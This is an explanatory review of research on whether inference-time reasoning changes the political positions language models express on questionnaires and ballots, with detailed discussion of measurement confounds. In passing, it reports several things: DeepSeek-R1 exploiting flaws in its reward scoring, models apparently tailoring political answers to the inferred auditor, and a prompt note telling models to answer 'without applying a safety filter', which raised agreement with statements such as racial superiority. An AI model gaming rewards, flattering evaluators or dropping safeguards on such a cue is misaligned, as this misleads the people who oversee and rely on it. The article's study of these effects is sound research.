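# Does more inference-time reasoning change the political positions language models express?

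## What it means for a model to reason first and to express a political position

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, after training on a very large amount of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since 2024, developers have released models that write out long reasoning before they answer. This is called inference-time reasoning because "inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. It has greatly raised scores in mathematics and programming. People also ask these models about taxes, immigration and abortion, and researchers have measured for years which way the answers lean politically. There have been far fewer experiments on whether written reasoning changes those answers.

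*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a change. The study put questions on contested subjects to ten models, all now several generations old. DeepSeek 2.5 answered "disagree", without giving any reasoning, to the statement "The primary goal of businesses should be to maximize profits for shareholders." The researchers then showed the model its answer and asked it to reconsider in writing. It wrote that employees, customers and communities matter, but that shareholders own the company and the company's main duty is to them. It then answered "strongly agree".

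The model and the statement were the same both times, but the second answer was three steps away on a five-step scale, on the other side of neutral. Kour and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a change of opinion, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen. Across their models, the share of answers that moved by half the scale or more on reconsideration ranged from almost none (GPT-4o) to 8% (a small Llama model). One reversal also doesn't show whether reasoning tends to push answers in a particular direction, makes them firmer or more guarded, or only scatters them.

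### How a model's own text shapes its answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

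P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. If the model writes a sentence about fiduciary duty, that sentence becomes part of the input to the next step, in much the same way as a sentence the user typed.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured models' political answers both before and after the model wrote a free answer. In their direct procedure, the prompt ended where the answer key belonged, and they recorded the probabilities of the four permitted keys. In their chat procedure, the model first wrote a free answer, which gave it, in their words, "a chance to explain, hedge, qualify, or reframe its answer". The researchers then added a short cue such as "Final answer key:" and recorded the probabilities of the same four keys.

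When a model answers a prompt x directly, its answer a is drawn from P(a | x). When it first writes out reasoning r, the probability of each answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r). These two probabilities need not be equal. Reasoning first could also make answers more or less consistent. Repeated runs will agree more than they do with direct answers if nearly every r leads to the same answer, and less if small differences early in r lead to different answers.

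### Three comparisons that share a name

Studies of "more reasoning" make three different comparisons, and a result from one does not carry over automatically to the others.

The oldest way to make a model reason before answering uses only a prompt. An instruction as simple as "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Kour and colleagues compared three prompts in this way. The direct prompt forbade explanation, the reasoning prompt asked for an analysis before the answer, and the self-reflection prompt showed the model its earlier response and asked it to confirm or change it. Each comparison used the same trained model, question and answer options, with default sampling settings. However, the worked examples changed along with the instructions.

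One of those examples was political. All three prompts included a sample question on raising taxes for people with high incomes. In the direct prompt, the sample answer was a slight increase. The reasoning prompt kept that answer but added a few lines weighing public services against investment and favoring moderation. In the self-reflection prompt, the sample answer changed from a slight increase to a significant one because of economic disparities, while a second example showed an answer left unchanged. A model under self-reflection therefore had more text to work from, an invitation to revise, and an example of a revision to the left. Each of these could have contributed to any shift in its answers.

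A second group of studies uses a thinking mode, a setting that turns a model's trained reasoning on or off or limits its length. The Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba have this setting. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the large models to reason, then trained them further on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The smaller models learned both modes by imitating the larger ones. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns thinking off by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, after which the model has learned to answer directly. A user can also set a limit on the length of the reasoning. When the model reaches it, the software cuts the reasoning off and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer from what it has.

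A thinking switch is the closest available option to an isolated test of reasoning, because the trained model stays fixed and the question can be worded identically in both modes. However, the two modes learned from different material. The training examples without reasoning covered creative writing, role-play and general question answering, while those with reasoning came from the mathematics, code, logic and science problems of the earlier training stages. The recommended sampling settings also differ. Qwen's developers used a temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is) of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without, and added a penalty on repetition when thinking was off. Debevc and colleagues ran each mode with its own recommended settings and token budget, so they describe their finding as a difference between two complete protocols and do not attribute it to reasoning alone.

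The least controlled comparison is between a reasoning-trained model, which has been trained to produce long chains of thought, and an ordinary model. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the usual pair because both were built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They also share an architecture, but little of their later training. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 went through supervised training on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, followed by a further round of reinforcement learning that included safety training. If R1 and V3 give different political answers, the cause may be the written reasoning or anything else that this later training changed. When the two models come from different companies, they don't share a base model either.

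### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how this produces reasoning. To train an early version, R1-Zero, the company gave the base model problems in mathematics, code and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, reasoning first and then answering. A program then checked the answer against the known solution, or ran the code against test cases. The reward depended on whether the result was correct and the attempt followed the required format, not on how the model reasoned.

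Training then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the format reward, the rewards (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the text of the right attempts, including their reasoning, more likely. If all 16 earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. During training, the chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and fresh starts, and R1-Zero's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

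The method requires a known solution, and no program can mark an answer to "Should taxes on high incomes rise?" as right or wrong. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how much revenue a tax would raise, but also on how much weight a person gives to equality, growth or liberty. When the Qwen developers prepared the data that first taught their models to reason, they removed queries that were not easily verifiable. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that a reliable reward is also hard to construct for tasks like writing. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded models for matching a given person's recorded opinions, which tests fidelity to that person and leaves open whose opinion is right.

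R1's training also includes general questions. In the last round, DeepSeek-AI added reward models, which score a reply by how closely it resembles replies marked as preferable or safe. The helpfulness preferences came from comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3, and the helpfulness score was based only on the final reply, not the reasoning before it. DeepSeek-AI used these preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. So when R1 reasons about a political question, it applies habits that were rewarded on checkable problems to a subject where its training rewarded, at most, replies that another model scored well. Its gains in mathematics are no good reason to expect reasoning to move it toward correct political positions, or toward any particular ones.

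### What counts as an expressed position

An expressed position is the political stance that a model's answer states or implies. The term does not mean that the model holds a belief. Similarly, Marjanović and colleagues call R1's chains of thought "thoughts" but do not assume that they resemble human thoughts. An expressed position may not extend to the model's other behavior. Kour and colleagues point out that a model that picks the pro-life option on a survey may not bring that stance to the advice it gives.

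Researchers elicit positions in four main ways. The most common is the questionnaire, especially the Political Compass Test. It has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The test converts the answers into scores on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the test but treats its scores only as positions on that instrument, not as evidence of unconstrained political reasoning.

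Voting-advice tests compare a test-taker's answers to questions about current policy with those of parties or politicians. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote are the most relevant here. Opinion surveys use questions that pollsters have already asked the public, so researchers can see which group of people a model's answers resemble. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) used 1,540 such questions from the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a polling organization.

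Open-ended requests let a model answer without fixed options. *PoliticsBench* (2026) uses 20 role-play scenarios, including one about a friend's remark when their city becomes a sanctuary city, and increases the pressure to take a stance over four stages. Other models then score the replies for political values and commitment. The test asks for a part labeled "Thinking" and a part labeled "Response", but the "Thinking" part reports thoughts and feelings within the role-play, which is different from using a thinking mode. The choice of format matters. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared multiple-choice with open-text answers and found that contested terminology in a question changed the strength of the expressed position and, for some models and formats, which side the model took.

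### The default lean, and what reasoning could change about it

Most models lean left of center on these instruments before anyone asks them to reason. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave a group of open models the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for Germany's 2025 election, in German and in English. They converted each model's agreement with five parties into hypothetical parliamentary seats and averaged the seats along a line from Die Linke on the left to the AfD on the right. Every model scored left of the midpoint, and the distance grew with model size, from 9% of the way to the left end for the smallest models to 14% for the middle group and 22% for the largest. The Greens occupy the midpoint, so it is less neutral than it sounds. By the same measure, the parliament Germans elected sits 37% to the right.

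Two of the models, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1, were reasoning models, and R1 had the median score. Both ranked where their middling size would predict, and they differed from the Llama and Mistral models in maker, training and date, so the ranking gives no evidence of an effect of reasoning in either direction.

Later studies found the same left lean in newer models. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six frontier models it tested leaned left on the Political Compass Test, a Pew typology quiz and the Pew survey items, but argues that the models may lean left partly to accommodate whoever seems to be asking. Debevc and colleagues found that the larger models among the eight they tested fell in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass.

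In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested 66 models on the Smartvote questionnaire, and all of them stood to the left of the center of the Swiss parliament. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. One model refused almost every time. Most of the other eight now agreed most with parties of the center and center-right, and a model's position on Smartvote did not predict its votes. Eight models is a small sample, and the change from four answer options to two accounts for some of the drop in agreement with the left, but Barmettler argues that the change in format does not explain the new pattern of agreement. The finding that models lean left therefore describes their answers to questionnaires, and a study that reports a shift under reasoning likewise describes a shift on the particular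 test it used.

Reasoning could change the direction, strength or hedging of a model's political answers. Direction is where the answers fall on average on a political scale. Strength is how far an answer is from neutral, on either side. Hedging means qualifying an answer, presenting several sides, choosing a neutral option or declining to take a side. Strength and hedging need separate attention because a model can pick "strongly agree" and still add reservations.

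The third is consistency, which comes in several forms. Repeat reliability is how similar the answers are when a researcher asks the same question again. Topical consistency is the extent to which answers to different questions on one topic support the same position. Prompt sensitivity is how much answers change when the wording, format or order of options changes but the content does not. An average hides all of these differences. For example, a model that strongly agrees with the shareholder statement on one run and strongly disagrees on the next has the same mean position as a model that answers "neutral" twice.

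## How a change in position is measured, and what can imitate one

Researchers compute several numbers from the same answers to measure direction, strength and consistency separately. Kour and colleagues give the five options on each question a value from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.5. The sign shows which side of the issue an answer takes. On their questions about artificial intelligence, negative values stand for caution and positive ones for optimism, so "strongly agree" scores −1 on whether government should regulate AI more. They ask each model every question five times.

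Let p be the value of a single answer, and p̄ the average of the repeated answers to one question. Then:

- direction = mean of p̄ over all questions
- strength = mean of |p| over all answers
- topical consistency = 1 − standard deviation of p̄ across the questions on one topic
- repeat reliability = 1 − mean of |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2 over all pairs of repeats of a question

Direction runs from −1 to 1, and the other three measures run from 0 to 1. The last three come from Kour and colleagues, who call strength the Non-Neutrality Index.

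Direction averages a model's answers with their signs, and strength averages their absolute values. If a model answers +1 on one run and −1 on the next, its direction is 0, its strength is 1 and its repeat reliability is 0. With five repeats, reliability can't fall below 0.4 unless the model sometimes refuses, because even a three-to-two split between the two ends of the scale leaves four of the ten pairs of runs in agreement. Scores therefore cluster near the top of the range, and small differences matter. A reliability of 0.90 means two runs differ on average by 0.2, or two-fifths of one step on the scale.

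Refusals need a separate scoring rule. To measure strength, Kour and colleagues score a refusal as 0, the same as a neutral answer. If reasoning makes a model refuse where it used to agree, its strength falls just as it would if the model had moved to neutral. To measure reliability, they place refusals off the scale, half a unit to the side of neutral, so that a switch from a neutral answer to a refusal still counts as a change.

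A model that answers "neutral" to everything gets a perfect score for topical consistency, because its answers have no spread. Kour and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (about -0.9) between strength and topical consistency, and interpreted it as a tension between holding strong opinions and holding consistent ones. Part of this correlation comes from the formulas. Answers close to zero cannot lie far apart, so a model whose answers become milder will tend to look more consistent, even if they fall on opposing sides as often as before.

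### One change, three possible reports

Suppose a model answers three questions on one topic with +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. It then reasons in writing and answers them again with +1, 0 and 0. Each answer has moved by one step.

| Measure | Direct answers | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Strength | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Topical consistency | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The standard deviation is 0.47 both times, so topical consistency doesn't change. (Dividing by one less than the number of questions, as many statistics programs do, gives a consistency of 0.42 both times.) Three studies could therefore correctly report different effects. A study of direction alone would report that the model's lean had doubled, a study of strength would report that reasoning made the model more moderate, and a study of topical consistency would find no effect.

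The table has no row for repeat reliability because the model answered each question only once in each condition. Without repeats, it is unclear whether the model would have answered +1, 0 and 0 on a second direct run, with no reasoning.

Offsetting answers are common in practice. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scale as American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters by asking them to vote on the same bills and cases and to answer the same survey questions. The models looked moderate overall, but the same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one question and to the right of strong Republicans on another. The paper concludes that the models' averages come from strong positions that offset each other, as some voters' do, rather than from middling opinions or a lack of opinions. If reasoning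 softened all of those positions equally, the overall average would barely move.

### How the Political Compass Test turns answers into coordinates

The makers of the Political Compass Test do not publish its scoring formula. Debevc and colleagues recovered it by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the test's website and recording the coordinates it returned. They fitted a linear model to 322 of these sheets. The model's typical error on the other 50 was about 0.003 points, on axes that run from −10 to 10. Each answer therefore adds or subtracts a fixed amount on one axis, whatever the other answers are.

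Of the 62 statements, 18 count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social axis. The remaining statement, about a free market needing restrictions on "predator multinationals", counts toward neither. Debevc and colleagues checked this by changing the answer to that statement on the official site, and the coordinates stayed the same.

Switching from one extreme option to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on an economic item and 0.47 on a social one. Both axes are about 20 points long (18 economic items × 1.11 and 43 social items × 0.47), but the economic score depends on fewer items, each with a larger average effect. If a model answers at random, the standard deviation is about 2.0 points for its economic score and 1.2 for its social score. A complete reversal on one economic item would therefore move the score more than the average shift of a third of a point that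 Debevc and colleagues measured when Qwen models used thinking mode.

Random guesses average out at the center of both axes. A model that always chooses "strongly disagree" also scores at the center of the economic axis, because agreement counts as left-wing on nine items and right-wing on the other nine. The social items split 12 to 31, so the same model scores 4.36 points from the center of the social axis. A model that always picked the first option listed would get this score, whatever the statements were about.

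To remove such effects, Debevc and colleagues asked each question in four arrangements, with the order of the options reversed, the order of the answer keys reversed, both, or neither. Averaging the four results puts a model that chooses by position or key, regardless of the statement, at the center of both axes. Averaging does not cancel a tendency to agree with everything, because a model with that tendency picks "agree" wherever it appears.

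A score near the center can therefore mean moderation, guessing or a preference for certain positions. The smallest model the researchers tested, Gemma 3 1B, picked one of the two outer options on 79% of economic items, yet its answers pointed left exactly half the time, as they would by chance. Its central score came from strong answers with no overall direction. When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, it took nearly the same sides as before, but more mildly. It chose outer options on 21% of economic items instead of 61%, while the share of its answers pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

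The test has no neutral option, which also limits how moderate a model can appear. A model that concludes "it depends" after reasoning still has to pick "agree" or "disagree", and the score counts that answer as a stance. The test's center doesn't represent the average citizen either, because the middle of public opinion differs between countries and has moved since the test was created in 2001.

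### Randomness in the answer and sensitivity to the prompt

A single run of a questionnaire gives one score, and the next run may give another. Debevc and colleagues separate two sources of this variation with a standard identity, the law of total variance. If C is the score on one axis and s is a version of the prompt, then:

Var(C) = mean over s of Var(C | s) + variance over s of E(C | s)

The first term measures how much the score varies under a fixed prompt because the model spreads its probability over several options. The second measures how much the expected score moves when the prompt changes. The prompts varied in language, instructions, answer keys, option order and other features, with 300 combinations for each setup. Changing the language alone often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

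Lowering the temperature shifts variation from randomness within each prompt to differences between wordings. Suppose an item contributes +0.5 or −0.5 to a score, and a model has a 51% chance of giving the +0.5 answer under one wording and a 49% chance under another. At a temperature of 1, nearly all the variance (0.2499 out of 0.25) is randomness within each prompt. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, which is +0.5 under the first wording and −0.5 under the second, so the whole 0.25 comes from the wording.

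Debevc and colleagues found this pattern in the larger models. Total variation stayed roughly flat as they changed the temperature, but its source changed, much more in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models. Giving the same answer every time at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence of a firm position. Aldahoul and colleagues found that 43 models gave almost identical answers on repeated runs at that setting. They also shuffled the answer options, a more demanding check, and all but the smallest model stayed largely consistent.

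Written reasoning adds another source of variation, because two runs with the same prompt can produce different arguments and so different final answers. A study that generates only one text for each version of the prompt cannot distinguish this variation from the effect of the prompt. Debevc and colleagues say that more repeated generations would help to separate the two, and that a cleaner test of thinking mode would use identical prompts and sampling settings in both modes.

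### What else changes when a model writes first

Adding reasoning usually also changes the answer format from a forced choice to free text. *Framing the Narrative* warns that multiple-choice formats can pick up acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement, which open text does not invite in the same way. Debevc and colleagues also compared their direct procedure with ordinary chat, where the model wrote a reply without thinking mode. Scores in chat were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly, and the uncertainty intervals include zero, so the difference may be noise. It is still larger than the shift they found between chat with and without thinking. In a study that compared only direct and reasoned answers, it would have looked like an effect of reasoning.

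Researchers then have to match each reply to an answer option. Debevc and colleagues had each model classify its own replies, then checked the classifications against explicit statements such as "Strongly disagree" near the end of the replies. The two agreed in 95.0% of cases overall, but in only 75.3% and 88.0% for the two smallest Gemma models. These figures cover only replies in which both the classification and the explicit statement were unambiguous, so they exclude the replies that are hardest to classify, which weigh both sides and never name an option.

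Automatic extraction can do much worse than that. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking. Jo's first scoring program searched the replies for fixed word patterns and disagreed with human labels on 62.5% of new test cases. Jo replaced it with a language model that matched the human labels in 96.9% of cases.

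The same experiment nearly produced a false result about reasoning. In the first full run, Jo limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. With thinking on, the wrong-answer rate ranged from 45% to 95% across five versions of the prompt, and thinking appeared to help. But 35 of the thinking runs contained no recommendation, and in 31 of those the limit had cut the model off mid-reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the wrong-answer rate rose to between 85% and 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared. The same error can occur with a political questionnaire. If the scoring treats a missing answer as neutral or as a refusal, cutting off the longest chains of thought will make a model look more moderate or more reluctant to answer.

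Raising the limit on reasoning tokens does not guarantee more reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of biases in managerial decisions, requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at these limits. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 at every limit, because the service converted all three into the same level of effort. Comparing GPT-5.1's answers across these limits would therefore not show the effect of more reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls and a thinking version of Qwen3 did so in 52%, and reasoning could not be turned off in either model.

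Kraishan therefore analyzed the number of tokens actually used. This is more accurate, but it means the model, rather than the experimenter, controls the length of the reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) illustrates the problem. The study gave models estimation questions with a threshold, and in most models longer reasoning went with less bias. For Claude Opus 4.7, this held on eight of nine questions. But most models also wrote more when their first estimate fell on what the study labels the "bad" side of the threshold. That starting point could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias, so the correlation is not evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias. In a political test, a model might similarly write most on questions where its answer would be close to neutral anyway.

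### Option order and longer reasoning

A model's tendency to choose options by their place in a list is easy to mistake for a political lean, and reasoning can strengthen that tendency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on economic choices, with and without having them explain their reasoning first. Its measure of position bias is zero for a model that ignores the order of the options. With reasoning, the measure rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B, and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so its bias switched to the opposite position. Reasoning also generally made the choices more deterministic. Repeated runs with the options in a fixed order could therefore agree more often for reasons that have little to do with what the options say.

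*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, answering questions from a set of documents. The performance of reasoning models depended less on where the relevant document was placed. Both findings can be true. A question about documents has a correct answer that reasoning can find, while a choice between economic options depends on preference and may give the model less basis for settling on an answer. The comparisons also differ, since one study changed the prompt given to the same models and the other compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. The economic choices are the closer analogy for opinion questions, but results from four models with eight or nine billion parameters are limited evidence about today's largest systems. Both studies compare more reasoning with less, and neither shows that position bias grows steadily as a chain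 of thought gets longer. Testing that by sorting answers by length would run into the problem described in *Value Leakage*.

Suppose that reasoning leads a model at the center of the Political Compass Test's social axis to choose the first option on a tenth of the statements, with "strongly disagree" always listed first. Its expected score moves by 0.44 points, which looks like a change of direction even though its response to the content has not changed. If the researchers average over Debevc and colleagues' four arrangements, the same habit instead shrinks whatever score the model had by about a tenth, which looks like moderation. Reporting the scores for each arrangement separately would reveal both effects.

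### The same models on a questionnaire and on a ballot

The choice of questions can also change a model's apparent position. In the clearest case, Barmettler's Swiss study, the models stood left of center on the Smartvote questionnaire but voted nearer the center on 48 real referendums. Barmettler compared the models' answers to 67 Smartvote policy questions with those of 184 members of parliament, and their referendum votes with the parties' official voting recommendations.

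For each of eight leading models, Barmettler correlated how far right each party stood with how much the model agreed with it. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire, so agreement fell toward the right, and +0.34 on the referendums, where all eight correlations were positive or flat. None of the eight referendum correlations was significant by itself, but the change between the two tests was significant (p = 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models). From the questionnaire to the referendums, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and agreement with the center-right FDP by only 6.

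The answer scales account for part of the fall. Smartvote answers take the values 0, 25, 75 and 100, and the agreement score squares the differences between them. If the model answers "rather yes" and a party answers "rather no", this lowers agreement by a quarter of the maximum, while a "yes" against a "no" on a ballot lowers it by the full amount, whichever party the model is compared with.

Reluctance to approve anything is another possible cause. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals on which yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those on which yes was the conservative vote, so its record is better described as caution about change than as a lean to the right. Such caution still affects the score, because a progressive voter would have approved 23 of the proposals and a conservative 17, so a model that rejected every proposal would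 side with the conservatives more often. If reasoning made a model more cautious, a ballot like this could show a shift to the right.

Some models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the majority of Swiss voters 97.9% of the time. For the models with known release dates, Barmettler found no significant difference between referendums held before and after release, though few were held after. Memorized results would not explain why a model's votes matched one party's recommendations more than another's.

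In both tests, Barmettler set the temperature to 0 and told the models to reply with one of the permitted answers and nothing else. This instruction limits the visible reply but does not by itself turn off a thinking mode, so the study does not compare models with and without reasoning. It did vary the length of the ballot text, from a summary alone to a version that added background and arguments from both sides. Each model gave the same vote across the versions in 81% to 96% of cases, although Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text. Repeating the study with visible reasoning would require a different scoring program, because the original counts a ballot reply of several paragraphs as a refusal.

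## Whether reasoning moves answers left or right

Most of the direct evidence on direction comes from one experiment, in which Debevc and colleagues gave four Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the models scored slightly further left on economics, by 0.33 points on an axis from −10 to 10, and showed no clear shift on the social axis. Few other studies have switched reasoning on and off and scored the answers from left to right. Kour and colleagues compared prompts, and their results mainly concern the strength and consistency of answers. The remaining evidence comes from rankings of different models, which differ in much more than reasoning, and from moral dilemmas, which don't have left-wing or right-wing answers.

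### Four Qwen models with thinking on and off

The models had about 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Debevc and colleagues tested each model in English under six conditions. In one, the prompt gave the model no political role. In the other five, it told the model to answer as a left-libertarian, a right-libertarian, a left-authoritarian, a right-authoritarian or a centrist. They used 300 versions of the prompt for each combination of model and condition, and they used the chat procedure for both modes.

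Across 24 pairs of results matched on model, role and prompt, thinking moved the economic score left by an average of 0.33 points (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56). The social score moved an average of 0.20 points toward the libertarian end, but the interval includes zero. The 8B model moved toward the authoritarian end, while the other three sizes moved toward the libertarian end.

With thinking off, the models still wrote a reply before the researchers extracted an answer, and some of the prompts asked for explicit reasoning in that reply. The experiment therefore compares trained thinking with ordinary written answers. If writing an argument moves a model's position, some of that movement occurred in both modes and isn't included in the 0.33-point difference between them.

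The average also covers all six conditions, so it doesn't show how far the models' default answers moved. Suppose thinking pushed the two left-wing roles one point further left and changed nothing in the other four conditions. The average shift would be −0.33, but a user who gave the model no role would see no change. Debevc and colleagues conclude that reasoning can move the scores of models that play a political role, but does not reliably make their politics more moderate.

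### How large a third of a point is

Fully reversing the answer to one economic statement moves the score by 1.11 points on average, so each of the three steps between the extremes moves it by roughly 0.37. A model could produce the whole shift by changing one of its 18 economic answers by one step, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

Other changes to the test shifted scores more for the same group of models. In the table, negative numbers mean further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis.

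| What changed | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on instead of off (Qwen 3) | −0.33 | −0.20 (interval includes zero) |
| Ordinary chat instead of multiple choice | −0.65 (interval includes zero) | −0.72 (interval includes zero) |
| Thinking chat instead of multiple choice (Qwen 3) | −1.91 | −1.54 |
| Language of the test | often 0.5 to 0.8, either way | often 0.5 to 0.8, either way |
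| A note in the chat prompt to accept each statement's premise | −0.01 to +0.81 | +0.59 to +3.12 |

The note in the last row told the model to accept the premise "without applying a safety filter". It raised the social score in all 12 chat setups, and even the smallest increase was larger than the average effect of thinking on either axis. Much of the rise came from models agreeing more with statements they usually reject, such as one on racial superiority.

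Assigning political roles had by far the largest effects. Under multiple choice, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis with no role, −7.42 when told to answer as a Marxist, and +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. This range of over 14 points is more than 40 times the average shift from thinking. A person who wants a right-wing answer from such a model can get one by assigning it a right-wing role, and turning thinking off would have little effect by comparison.

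### Why the shift may not come from reasoning alone

Debevc and colleagues do not attribute the shift to reasoning alone, because each mode ran with its own recommended settings. The thinking runs used a slightly lower temperature, which made them less random, but also a higher top-p (0.95 against 0.80), which made them more random. Top-p limits each choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to that share, so a higher value admits less likely tokens. The net effect of these two differences on a political score is hard to predict. The thinking runs could also generate up to 8,192 new tokens, against 4,096 for the others.

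Sampling settings may matter little. For *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), Kamal, Prakash and colleagues varied three of them in five models and found a minimal effect on the scores overall. The exception was the number of beams (candidate texts that some methods develop in parallel), which affected scores in only some of the models. This result makes sampling settings less likely to explain the whole Qwen shift. They still could, because the shift is small, at a third of a point, and a setting that hardly changes a short answer could have more influence over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

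Even with identical settings in both modes, four models from one family would be weak support for a general claim. Debevc and colleagues calculated their interval by repeatedly resampling the four models and averaging the shifts in each sample. This interval cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest of the four observed shifts, so it provides little evidence of how a fifth model would shift. If each model were equally likely to move left or right, all four would still move in the same direction one time in eight.

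The four sizes aren't fully independent tests either. They come from one company, and the smaller Qwen 3 models were trained to imitate larger ones in both modes. If a large model's reasoning tends to move its answers left, the smaller models could have picked up that tendency in training. Testing one model from each of four families would give better evidence about reasoning in general than testing four sizes of Qwen.

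### Scores that vary less from prompt to prompt

Thinking affected the spread of the scores more consistently than their average. Debevc and colleagues measured how much a model's score varied over the 300 prompts for each role. On the social axis, the standard deviation was smaller with thinking in all 24 pairs, and the median ratio of the standard deviation with thinking to that without was 0.56. On the economic axis, it was smaller in 16 of the 24 pairs, and the median ratio was 0.85.

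Both modes used the same 62 statements and the same scoring, so the unequal number of social and economic statements can't explain why the spread of social scores narrowed more. The different sampling settings could explain part of it. Because each version of the prompt got only one reply, the narrower spread could mean that thinking makes a model less sensitive to wording, makes repeated runs more alike, or both.

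Debevc and colleagues warn against treating the steadier scores as a better measurement of the same political position, because the scores also moved. When a model in thinking mode reaches similar answers under many wordings, its result is more repeatable, but it can still differ from the one a user would get with thinking off.

### The larger gap between multiple choice and thinking chat

The largest shift linked to thinking in this experiment is between multiple choice, the direct procedure with no written reply, and thinking on. The Qwen models scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian with thinking on than under multiple choice. The economic gap is almost six times the gap between thinking on and thinking off. A study that compared only thinking on with multiple choice could report that reasoning moves models left by nearly two points.

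That reading rests on only 12 matched prompts per model, as does the comparison between multiple choice and ordinary chat. The two conditions also differ in more than the amount of reasoning, because the model goes from choosing a key to writing out its reasoning and composing a reply, which is then classified. Some of the gap may therefore come from writing a reply.

Subtracting the gap for ordinary chat does not isolate the effect of thinking, because the two gaps cover different sets of models. The Gemma models ran in ordinary chat but have no thinking mode. The subtraction gives an economic difference of 1.26 points (between −1.91 and −0.65), far more than the 0.33 from the direct comparison. The direct comparison uses far more matched prompts and is the better estimate of what changes when a user turns thinking on.

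### Bias scores without a direction

OpenAI has also tested its models with and without thinking, using a measure that doesn't distinguish left from right. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 prompts, some neutral and some politically slanted, on 100 topics. The test scores five kinds of bias, of which the most common were stating personal opinions, covering one side more than the other, and escalating a user's charged language. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models in both its instant and thinking modes.

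The improvement therefore did not depend on thinking. The figure compares GPT-5 with its predecessors and does not show whether one mode was slightly better than the other. A model could also score as less biased on this test by giving fewer opinions of any kind, without the opinions it does give moving left or right.

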